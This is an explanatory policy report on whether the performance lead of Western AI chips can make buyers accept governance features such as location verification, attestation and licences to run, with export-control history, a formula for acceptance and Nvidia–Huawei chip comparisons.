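# The performance lead of Western AI chips as leverage for chip governance

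## What is a governed AI chip, and what can a buyer use instead?

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but it has had trouble enforcing the restrictions because neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has had a reliable way to find out who holds a chip once it is abroad. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want the chips themselves to provide some of this information, for example by proving which country they are in.

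A chip of this kind is a governed chip. It carries features, or comes with conditions of sale, that let an outside party verify or limit where it runs or what it does. An ungoverned chip has neither. Other things being equal, a buyer would presumably take the ungoverned one. Supporters of chip governance count on other things not being equal, since the most advanced Western chips are considerably faster than their rivals. ("Western" is a loose word for chips that mostly American companies design and that Taiwanese, Korean, Japanese and Dutch companies help to make.)

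### What makes one chip better than another

An accelerator has two main components. The logic die is the piece of silicon that performs the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory dies beside the logic die, holds the data and feeds it in. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, Nvidia's Blackwell generation combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in a single package.

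A chip's arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can perform in a second. The speed depends on the number format, so a quoted figure means little unless the format is known. FP8 uses eight bits for each number and FP4 uses only four, which makes FP4 less precise but allows more operations in the same time. Huawei's Ascend 950, the leading Chinese accelerator of 2026, reaches 1 petaFLOPS (a thousand trillion operations a second) in FP8 and 2 petaFLOPS in FP4.

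Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data reaches the logic die from memory. It matters most when a model is writing its answer, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters. Processing the user's prompt takes more calculation per byte, so it depends less on bandwidth. Nvidia's 2024 H200 has the same logic die as its 2022 H100 but newer memory, in six stacks instead of five. IFP, a think tank, attributes the H200's better performance in running models to this memory.

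Links between chips matter because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for data from others. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei connects far more of its weaker chips, but this makes performance depend on where two chips sit in the network.

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed a user gets. In one measurement that Epoch AI cites, changing the software used to run models raised the output of the same Nvidia rack almost fivefold. Epoch AI judges Huawei's software platform, CANN, to be years behind Nvidia's, CUDA. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers.

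The table compares Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The 950DT is the version of the 950 with faster memory, and Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (FP4) | 13.5 petaFLOPS | 2 petaFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes a second | 4 terabytes a second |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | 72 | up to 8,192 (planned) |
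| Software | CUDA | CANN |
| Maker of the logic die | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China) |
| Makers of the memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC (China), plus smuggled foreign HBM |

The last two rows explain much of the first two. Nvidia and Huawei both rely on other companies' factories for logic dies and memory. TSMC can buy the most advanced lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on silicon. Export controls keep those machines from SMIC, so its transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's. HBM is also scarce in China. A teardown of Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the two Korean suppliers.

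Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, divides a chip's peak speed in an eight-bit format by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950DT reaches 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The unit is convenient but crude. The 950DT has about the same memory bandwidth as an H100, so it may be worth more than half of one for work that bandwidth limits, but its immature software may make it worth less. American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in the format used. An H100 scores about 15,800.

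### What the governance features do

Location verification means checking which country or site a chip is in. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a version that relies on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A few well-placed servers could be enough to show that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact location.

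Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software or configuration it runs. The chip signs a report with a key that only it should hold, and an outside party checks the signature and compares the report with the maker's reference values. Location verification depends on attestation. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes critics' objection that an owner could fool location checks with relays or artificial delays. Added delay seems a weak attack on the timing method, since it can only make a chip look farther from the server than it is. A more serious attack would be to extract the key and have a different machine, close to the server, answer in the chip's place. CNAS warned in 2024 that the H100's protections could not withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler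 has.

Under a third proposal, a chip needs a licence to run. The licence runs out after a certain number of operations or on a certain date, and the chip then slows down or stops unless it gets a new one. CNAS distinguishes this from a switch that would let someone turn the chip off at will. A buyer may see little difference, because whoever issues the licences can decline to renew them.

These features are at different stages. Attestation is a commercial product. Nvidia describes signing the evidence with certificates held on the device, and cloud customers already had their own reasons to want proof that nobody had tampered with a machine. Location verification became a product more recently, as part of Nvidia's monitoring service Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia presented as optional in December 2025 and has since made compulsory for some foreign customers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires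 Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service judges location from server data and communication delays. As late as March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association had called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia's own staff told him in private that they could do it. Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its later conduct fits it, though neither shows whether the checks would withstand an owner determined to defeat them.

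Requiring AI chips to have a licence to run is still only a proposal, although CNAS notes that some chip firms already sell operating licences that control individual features. Nvidia has rejected anything resembling a remote shutdown, writing in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and arguing that kill switches would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

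### The export controls behind the proposals

Anyone who buys a chip under American conditions has to allow for those conditions changing. The controls of October 2022 covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington tightened them in October 2023, when it also began to require licences for dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on, and added HBM in December 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have reached well beyond China, to what Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) called "second-tier" countries, but the government never enforced it. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported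 that Nvidia expected to write off as much as $5.5 billion. The administration reversed its H20 decision within months. In December 2025 it offered approved Chinese customers the much stronger H200, for a 25% fee to the US government, though Newsday noted that the offer excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* describes the move in January 2026 from presumed denial to case-by-case review. By late 2026 policy had tightened again. Nvidia said that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, and Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act.

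### The four substitutes

A buyer who dislikes the conditions can turn first to Chinese chips. Huawei is the largest supplier, and Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding production of their own designs. These chips carry no American conditions, but they are in limited supply and have the drawbacks listed in the table above.

Legacy chips are chips that were sold before governance features were required and are still in use. Accelerators last for several years, so the stock is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 processors in late 2026, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, so nearly all of that stock lies outside it. Some legacy chips could still be governed, since attestation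 already works on the H100 and an owner can install location software on a machine already in use. But the owner has to agree to this, whereas a feature built into the silicon would come with the chip.

Grey-market chips reach their users outside the maker's authorised channels. Smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, but investigators may need years to expose it. Future grey-market chips could well contain governance features, because they come off the same production lines as other chips. Such a chip is a real substitute only if its new owner can disable those features, or if nobody acts when it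 stops responding. CSIS points out that a lack of response is weak evidence of smuggling, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres have no outside connection.

A buyer's fourth option is to rent computing power, which location checks do not prevent. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad that run on Nvidia chips. Every chip in such a data centre may have been sold lawfully and be in its declared location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of where the largest AI systems are, notes that the locations in its data do not establish who uses a system that customers can reach through the cloud. The suppliers include neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. One of them, Megaspeed of Singapore, served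 Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), and is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

The Commerce Department responded with a rule in November 2026, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) summarises. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s. Operators must look into who owns their customers. The rule governs the user, and it depends more on the cloud company's records than on anything inside the chip.

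### The firm and its government

The buyer may be two parties with different interests, a firm and its government. The firm wants computing power at a good price. Chinese AI developers are using more domestic chips than before, but Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The government may care more about dependence on a foreign supplier, or about data a foreign chip could send abroad, and it can forbid a purchase that the firm wants to make. In July 2025, weeks after Washington lifted its restriction on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in that chip. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor.

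Outside China, a buyer and its government may have different interests. A neocloud in Malaysia may accept American software on its servers as a condition of doing business, while the Malaysian government makes separate demands. In November 2026 the country's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

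## How does a performance lead become bargaining power?

The argument for relying on the performance lead has five steps:

1. Governance features cost the buyer something, whether in money, performance, privacy or the risk of losing the use of the chip.
2. The buyer bears this cost only if the alternatives are worse.
3. The alternatives are worse now, because Western chips do more work for the money.
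4. The alternatives will improve.
5. The features must therefore be in place before the alternatives catch up.

### Who has made the argument

Most published proposals make only part of this argument. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, states the part about leverage most plainly. His model is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members and keep non-members from undercutting the arrangement. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe writes that this ability to exclude "undergirds the whole agreement", much as control of highly enriched uranium underlies nuclear agreements. He considers the ability real because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply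 chain. However, his condition for access mainly concerns governments' laws, and he includes on-chip features only as a more speculative tool.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) focuses on the features themselves. It points out that the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies in a few allied countries, so only those countries would have to agree for every leading chip to carry the features. It proposes that the Commerce Department promise access to export markets to chipmakers that build the features in. It calls for an early start because the risks from AI could become acute within several years, a reason that doesn't depend on how fast Chinese chips improve.

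CNAS's later working paper describes a more specific exchange. Exporters could expect approval for sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam if their chips had secure location verification, and refusal if they didn't. Kulp and colleagues at RAND worked on the same kind of exchange in a January 2024 paper whose subtitle refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" from the controls.

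Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* comes closest to tying the conditions to the lead. He recommends conditional controls for technologies "in areas where the US is ahead of the competition" and warns that broad bans drive demand toward foreign products. He would not use the features to justify sales to China or Russia, since a determined state might defeat them. Under his proposal, the buyers are in allied and neutral countries, and China matters mainly as a possible source of another supplier.

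*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more elaborate design, in which a separate processor guards the AI chip and can prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a treaty between rival blocs that would use this design. In its simple model, each bloc values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning. The blocs might still keep to the agreement if they saw a 10% chance of catastrophe without it. Such an agreement needs no performance lead to get started, because the motive for joining is to avoid catastrophe. But Aarne and Petrie accept that nothing in the mechanism would stop a country with its own chip production from making chips without these features,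 and a country is more likely to do that if its own chips are good.

Some think the lead is worth less than this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI further. If that is right, a buyer who turns down the best chips still has an alternative, and the dispute is about how good that alternative is.

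### Why dependence gives power

The idea that trade can give one country power over another is much older than AI chips. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Germany had gained influence over the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe through trade in the 1930s. He argued that a country gets power over a trading partner from its ability to stop the trade. The amount of power depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, and on how long and painful it would be to find another supplier or customer. It also depends on how lopsided the relationship is. Germany took a large share of its smaller partners' exports, but they accounted for only a small share of German trade, so a break would have hurt them far more.

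A chip buyer gains from a trade only as much as the chip on offer is better than the best substitute. A data centre may be worth billions to its owner, but the chip supplier has no leverage if another supplier could fill it equally well.

It is less certain that refusing a sale hurts the buyer more than the seller. Nvidia's expected write-off on the H20 showed that giving up sales can be expensive for a chipmaker. The US government bears much less of that loss and can order the chipmaker to refuse, so its threat to withhold chips is more believable than the chipmaker's own. This may be one reason why so many of the proposals work through export licences.

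### The acceptance condition

A short formula can describe how a buyer with a fixed budget chooses between governed and ungoverned chips. L is the performance lead of governed chips in useful work per dollar. If L is 3, a dollar spent on governed chips buys three times as much work as a dollar spent on the best ungoverned ones. The governance burden, b, is the share of the governed chip's value that the buyer loses, or expects to lose, because of the governance features and conditions.

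If the ungoverned chips would do 1 unit of work, the governed chips would do L units without the burden and (1 − b) × L units with it. The buyer accepts when

(1 − b) × L > 1

Rearranging gives b < 1 − 1/L, so the largest burden that the buyer will tolerate is 1 − 1/L.

| Lead (L) | Ungoverned chip's work per dollar, as a share of the governed chip's | Largest tolerable burden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
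| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

As the lead shrinks, the tolerable burden falls slowly at first and steeply near parity. When the lead halves from 10 to 5, the tolerable burden drops by only 10 percentage points. It drops by another 20 points when the lead halves to 2.5, and by another 40 when the lead halves to 1.25. A supplier could therefore lose most of its lead with little change in what buyers accept, then lose nearly all its leverage as the lead approaches parity.

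The curve has this shape because L is a ratio. The decline is even when measured by the middle column, since each percentage point that the ungoverned chip gains on the governed one lowers the ceiling by one point. If L halves at regular intervals, leverage will therefore fall slowly at first and then quickly, whereas it will fall steadily if the ungoverned chip gains the same number of points every year.

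The condition uses work per dollar, so price matters as well as speed. A chipmaker that raises its price uses up some of the surplus that would otherwise offset the burden of governance. With a lead of 1.25, a 25% price increase removes the whole surplus. The US government's fee on the H200 has a similar effect, to the extent that the buyer pays it.

### What goes into the burden

Estimating b is the hard part. The hardware is probably its smallest component. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an increase in security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost "would not be fatal" to their proposal. This fits the formula, since a chip that costs 10% more does about 9% less work per dollar, and a lead of just over 1.1 makes up for that. Location checks that run purely in software should cost even less, since CNAS's working paper cites an estimate of under $1 million to implement them.

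Limits on use can reduce the chips' value far more, depending on the buyer. One feature in the same paper, bandwidth bottlenecking, restricts how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The buyer can still run AI models but cannot connect enough chips to train the largest ones. A company that only wants to run models for its customers loses almost nothing, while a developer that hopes to train a leading model might lose most of the chips' value.

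The fear of losing the chips altogether is harder to estimate, and when the lead is small, a slight increase in that fear can decide a sale. In an invented example, a data-centre company could buy ungoverned chips that would do 100 units of work. The governed chips lose 5% of their value to hardware costs and a further 5% to paperwork, and the company sees a 10% chance that a dispute between governments will make them useless on arrival. What remains is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%, so b is about 19%. If the lead is 3, the governed chips are worth 244 units and the company readily buys them. If it is 1.25, they are worth just over 101 and the company barely accepts. Now suppose that an alarming news story about kill switches leads the company to raise its estimate of the danger from 10% to 15%. With a lead of 3, the governed chips are still worth 230 units, but with a lead of 1.25 they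 fall to 96 and the company refuses.

This calculation treats a small chance of losing everything as equal to a small certain loss. A company that could not survive without its chips would presumably give the risk more weight and might split its order between suppliers.

Some features may also save the buyer trouble. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that accurate location reports could "reduce the compliance burden", because owners could show that they had not passed their chips to a restricted customer. Burga gives a precedent from 2016, when the Commerce Department exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. The major American cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard. But encryption protected the customer's own data, which a location check does not obviously do.

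### Why the features would have to come first

The argument that the features must be established first because the alternatives will improve assumes that some effect of an early start will outlast the lead. A buyer makes the comparison again with each new purchase. If L has fallen to 1 by the next order, the buyer can refuse governed chips then, no matter how many it accepted earlier.

The chips already installed would last at least a few years and would still carry their features. A buyer whose chips have run for years without interference may also see less danger of a cut-off than it once did, which reduces b. The rival producer might also adopt the same features under an agreement, leaving the buyer no ungoverned chip to turn to. CNAS adds that governments need not use the features as soon as they exist, so an early mandate could be a precaution. But an unused feature gives buyers little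 evidence about how a government would use it.

### When ungoverned chips are scarce

The formula assumes that the buyer could spend its whole budget on ungoverned chips. Chinese chips are in limited supply, so this may not be possible. Let s be the share of the budget that the buyer could spend on them. If it refuses the governed chips, it gets only s units of work, so it accepts when (1 − b) × L is greater than s, and the ceiling rises to 1 − s/L. Suppose that the two kinds of chip are equally good but the buyer can get only half the ungoverned ones it wants. It will then tolerate a burden of up to 50%, where the table allows none. (This ignores whatever else the buyer might do with the unspent money, which would lower the figure.)

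Leverage could therefore outlast the performance lead for as long as rival factories cannot make enough chips. But a buyer can take every ungoverned chip on offer and fill the rest of its data centre with governed ones. The governance features would then cover only part of its computing, and it would run the work it most wanted to hide on the ungoverned chips. A supplier could forbid its customers to use anyone else's chips, but that would be a much more demanding condition than a location check.

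A government can also create the scarcity by law, through export limits. Burga wrote his proposal for the tiered export rules of January 2025, which allowed a firm in a middle-tier country to import up to 1,700 H100s, or their equivalent, each year without a licence. These were then worth about $42.5 million. For countries he considered likely smuggling routes, he would have cut the limit to 200 but kept it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. Neither kind of chip would have a performance lead over the other, but a firm that wanted 1,700 chips and could otherwise get only 200 would tolerate a burden of up to 88% (1 − 200/1,700). It would do so only while no foreign supplier could provide the other 1,500, which again depends on how good the foreign chips are.

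### When a government will not accept foreign control

If a government regards foreign control over its computers as unacceptable, b is 100%. The left side of the condition is then zero for every value of L, so even an enormous lead will not produce a sale. China's refusal of the H200 may be an example of this.

A government may also object for reasons other than principle. Unlike any single firm, it may consider that every order for a foreign chip is one its own chipmakers do not get. Both the firm and its government have to accept the sale, so whichever sees the larger burden decides whether it goes ahead.

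Aarne and Petrie suggest making the control less foreign by putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device would lock itself if their outputs did not match, so neither bloc could exploit a hidden back door in its own processor. The duplication accounts for the rise in overhead from 5% to 10% mentioned above, which seems a small increase for removing an objection that might otherwise be insurmountable. The two blocs would still need a protective enclosure that both trusted. Aarne and Petrie do not think that one bloc could safely supply the whole security processor for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let the supplier restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

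O'Keefe would compensate the buyer instead. His agreement would offer states benefits such as subsidised use of advanced AI models, reserved computing capacity or cash. If these are worth t, in the same units of work as before, the buyer accepts when (1 − b) × L + t is greater than 1. With the chips at parity and a burden of 20%, the benefits would have to be worth more than 20% of what the ungoverned chips could do. In this formula, large enough benefits offset even a burden of 100%, but a government that objects on principle may refuse them. O'Keefe also warns that a state could accept shared chips or models, then leave the agreement and keep them. He expects competition from China, which may offer technological aid with fewer conditions.

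### When one Western vendor sells without conditions

L compares a governed chip with the best ungoverned chip on the market, whoever makes it. Suppose that every Western chipmaker but one adds the features, and that the exception sells a chip 80% as good per dollar as the leader's. L is then 1.25 at most, even though Huawei's products have not changed, and the largest burden that any vendor can impose is 20%. If the exception's chip is as good per dollar as the leader's, no vendor can impose any burden. A larger burden also gives each chipmaker more reason to leave out the features, because it could win the customers they put off.

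The Western suppliers therefore hold this leverage as a group, and any one of them can lose it for the rest. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends against unilateral export controls "when alternative suppliers exist". A common rule should be easier to enforce here than in most industries. A chip designer that refused to add the features would still need a factory, and O'Keefe puts TSMC's share of advanced AI chip production at 90%. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. A few governments could therefore stop a designer from avoiding the rule if they agreed to, which is why CNAS wants American diplomats to raise the subject with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

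Burga nevertheless advises against requiring all American chipmakers to add features that still need years of research. A blanket rule could force them to install mechanisms that are not commercially viable, which would damage the competitiveness the argument depends on. He would let each company decide whether to seek certification for its chips. This reduces the risk of a bad feature, but Western chips without the features would remain on the market, and only the import caps would stop buyers from choosing them.

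### Why buyers look for a way out

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a few governments can gain so much power over a worldwide network. Many such networks run through a small number of hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. American officials used its records to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and Iranian banks lost access to it in 2012.

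Governed chips could let an authority see where they are, through location verification, and stop them from working, through a required licence to run. A buyer might accept the monitoring but not the risk of a shutdown. SWIFT gives such a buyer some reason to worry, because it was used first to monitor transactions and later to exclude banks.

Farrell and Newman also expected the targets of this kind of power to look for ways around it. Once a government sees that another can cut it off, it has a reason to pay for an alternative, even one that is worse and more expensive for years. According to CNAS's working paper, controls on every chip with American parts or tools likewise encourage foreign firms to remove American suppliers, which weakens American leverage in the longer term. CSIS adds that if American chips are associated with built-in enforcement, foreign competitors may have room to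 offer "trusted alternatives".

In the formula's terms, a government that subsidises its own chip industry is paying now for a lower L later. A firm would seldom find this worthwhile, because it would bear the cost alone while its competitors shared the benefit. A government can spread the cost over the whole economy, and may value the independence for its own sake. O'Keefe concedes that if China succeeded in building an independent chip industry, his agreement would be "seriously weakened" unless China were admitted to it.

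## How large is the lead today, and by which measure?

Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as much FP4 arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, but at plausible prices Huawei offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia. How much governance a buyer will accept therefore depends on the work it wants to do, as well as on which chips it can legally buy.

### Chip against chip

The table covers Nvidia's B300 and its successor, Rubin, which was due in the second half of 2026. The 910C was Huawei's flagship in 2025. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT share logic dies, but the 950PR has cheaper, slower memory. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's September 2026 report on Huawei. The FP8 speeds and some of the memory sizes come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, with one correction explained below.

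| | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed (petaFLOPS) | 13.5 | 35 | no FP4 | 2 | 2 |
| FP8 speed (petaFLOPS) | about 5 | 17.5 | no FP8 | 1 | 1 |
| H100-equivalents | about 2.5 | about 9 | about 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 279 | 288 | 128 | 128 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 8 | 22 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
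| Link to other chips, one way (terabytes a second) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Price | about $40,000 (assumption) | no figure | no figure | $6,900 to $9,700 (press report) | about $20,000 (assumption) |

The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in FP4 arithmetic but has only twice its memory bandwidth. Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950DT and has 5.5 times its bandwidth.

The 910C counts for more H100-equivalents than the newer 950. Epoch AI rates the 910C in a 16-bit format because it has no FP8 mode, and the production estimates imply that each chip equals about 0.8 of an H100. Huawei gave the 950 smaller logic dies, about 400 square millimetres rather than about 665, probably because SMIC can make small dies with fewer defects. The 950 improves on the 910C mainly in the low-precision formats that AI developers increasingly use.

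Published comparisons often mix "sparse" and "dense" speeds. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and the sparse figure is their rated speed when half of a model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. It is double the dense figure, but few models fit the pattern, so the dense figure is the better guide. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at 4 petaFLOPS in FP8, which appears to be the sparse figure, since the H200 uses the same logic die as the H100, and that die has a dense speed of 1.98 petaFLOPS. Its figure of 1 petaFLOPS for Huawei's 950DT is dense. The list therefore makes the H200 look four times as fast as the 950DT, when its dense speed is about twice as high. Tom's Hardware also concludes that Huawei's next chip, at 2 petaFLOPS, will reach only half the H200's speed, but their dense speeds would be about equal. Its figure of 10 petaFLOPS for the B300 also appears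 to be sparse, so the table above uses half that.

The lag in years also depends on the number format. In FP8, the 950DT is half as fast as the H100, which began shipping in 2022. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes from this that Huawei is about four years behind, though the lag is strictly more than four years because the 950DT does not yet match the H100. But a customer who can use FP4 gets 2 petaFLOPS from the 950DT, about the same as from the H100 in FP8, since the H100 has no FP4 mode.

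### What a dollar buys

Huawei has published no official price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 0.34 trillion FP4 operations a second per dollar and the 950DT provides 0.10 trillion, so L is about 3.4. Under the acceptance condition, a buyer whose work depends on arithmetic would tolerate a governance burden of up to 1 − 1/3.4, or about 70%. Both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar, so L is 1 for work that depends on bandwidth, and the buyer would tolerate no burden.

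Training depends mostly on arithmetic. A company that serves a finished model to the public needs arithmetic to process prompts and bandwidth to write answers, so its ceiling is somewhere between zero and 70%.

These results are only as good as the assumed Ascend price:

| Price of a 950DT | Lead in arithmetic per dollar | Largest tolerable burden | Lead in bandwidth per dollar | Largest tolerable burden |
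|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.7 | 41% | 0.5 | none |
| $20,000 | 3.4 | 70% | 1.0 | none |
| $30,000 | 5.1 | 80% | 1.5 | 33% |

Huawei's arithmetic may be cheaper than the middle row suggests. Dear Hueman's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR Wins ByteDance and Alibaba Orders* (2026), a minor website's summary of Reuters reporting, gives a price of $6,900 to $9,700 for a 950PR card. According to TechRadar, the card reaches 1.56 petaFLOPS in FP4, somewhat less than the chip's full rating. For a buyer who wanted only arithmetic and chose this card over the 950DT, the B300's lead per dollar would be between 1.5 and 2.1, and the largest tolerable burden between 33% and 52%. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, where its slow memory matters least.

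A chip's price is also only part of what its owner pays. Seven weak chips need more servers, cables and floor space than one strong chip, so counting those costs would raise Nvidia's lead above the figures in the table.

### What a watt buys

The best available per-watt figures are for the previous generation of chips. They compare Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Huawei system does 2.3 times less work per watt, while *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the difference at 2.6 times. The two figures are not independent, because both articles draw on the work of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Since CloudMatrix uses about four times as much power, it should do roughly 1.7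 times the work of the Nvidia rack.

If a buyer's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run, L is therefore about 2.3 to 2.6, and the largest tolerable burden is about 57% to 62%. Performance per watt may matter less to buyers in China, where Patel and colleagues describe power as abundant. The lead per watt may well have grown since. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, but there is no equally good comparison for the Ascend 950.

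### How larger systems narrow the gap

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. In CloudMatrix 384, which fills 16 racks, any chip can send data to any other at 0.4 terabytes a second. An Nvidia chip can send data at 0.9 terabytes a second within its rack, but only 0.1 to other racks. A job that needs 200 closely linked chips would fit within Huawei's fast network but not Nvidia's.

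This works particularly well for mixture-of-experts models, a common type made up of many smaller networks called experts. The model passes each piece of text to only a few experts. If the operator spreads the experts over more chips, each chip has fewer to store and run. The messages between chips are frequent but very small, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them.

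The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, is far larger. It connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, with a combined FP4 speed of about 16,400 petaFLOPS, equal to that of 17 racks of B300s. But Huawei cannot connect so many chips at full speed. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system, and data travelling between distant chips has to share connections. The advertised link speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, which may be much higher than the rate at which the data arrives.

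Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published two figures that would help settle the matter: the speed between any two chips, and the bisection bandwidth, which is how much data can pass between the two halves of the system at once. No one has published enough results from real workloads to show how much of the system's rated speed a large training run would get.

A larger system does not make each operation cheaper, however. The buyer still needs almost seven 950s for every B300 and must also pay for the network. CloudMatrix uses 14 optical transceivers per chip, which convert electrical signals to light. Large systems mainly let Huawei's customers run models that would otherwise be too big or too slow for its chips, and use more of the chips' speed.

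### The software gap

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and has improved it ever since. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* why it is hard for developers to switch away from it. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, so developers who switch must rewrite much of their code and give up Nvidia's finely tuned libraries. Most AI developers work in PyTorch, a free programming framework whose maintainers test new features on CUDA first. Huawei's CANN connects to PyTorch through a separate adapter, and changes to PyTorch can break it.

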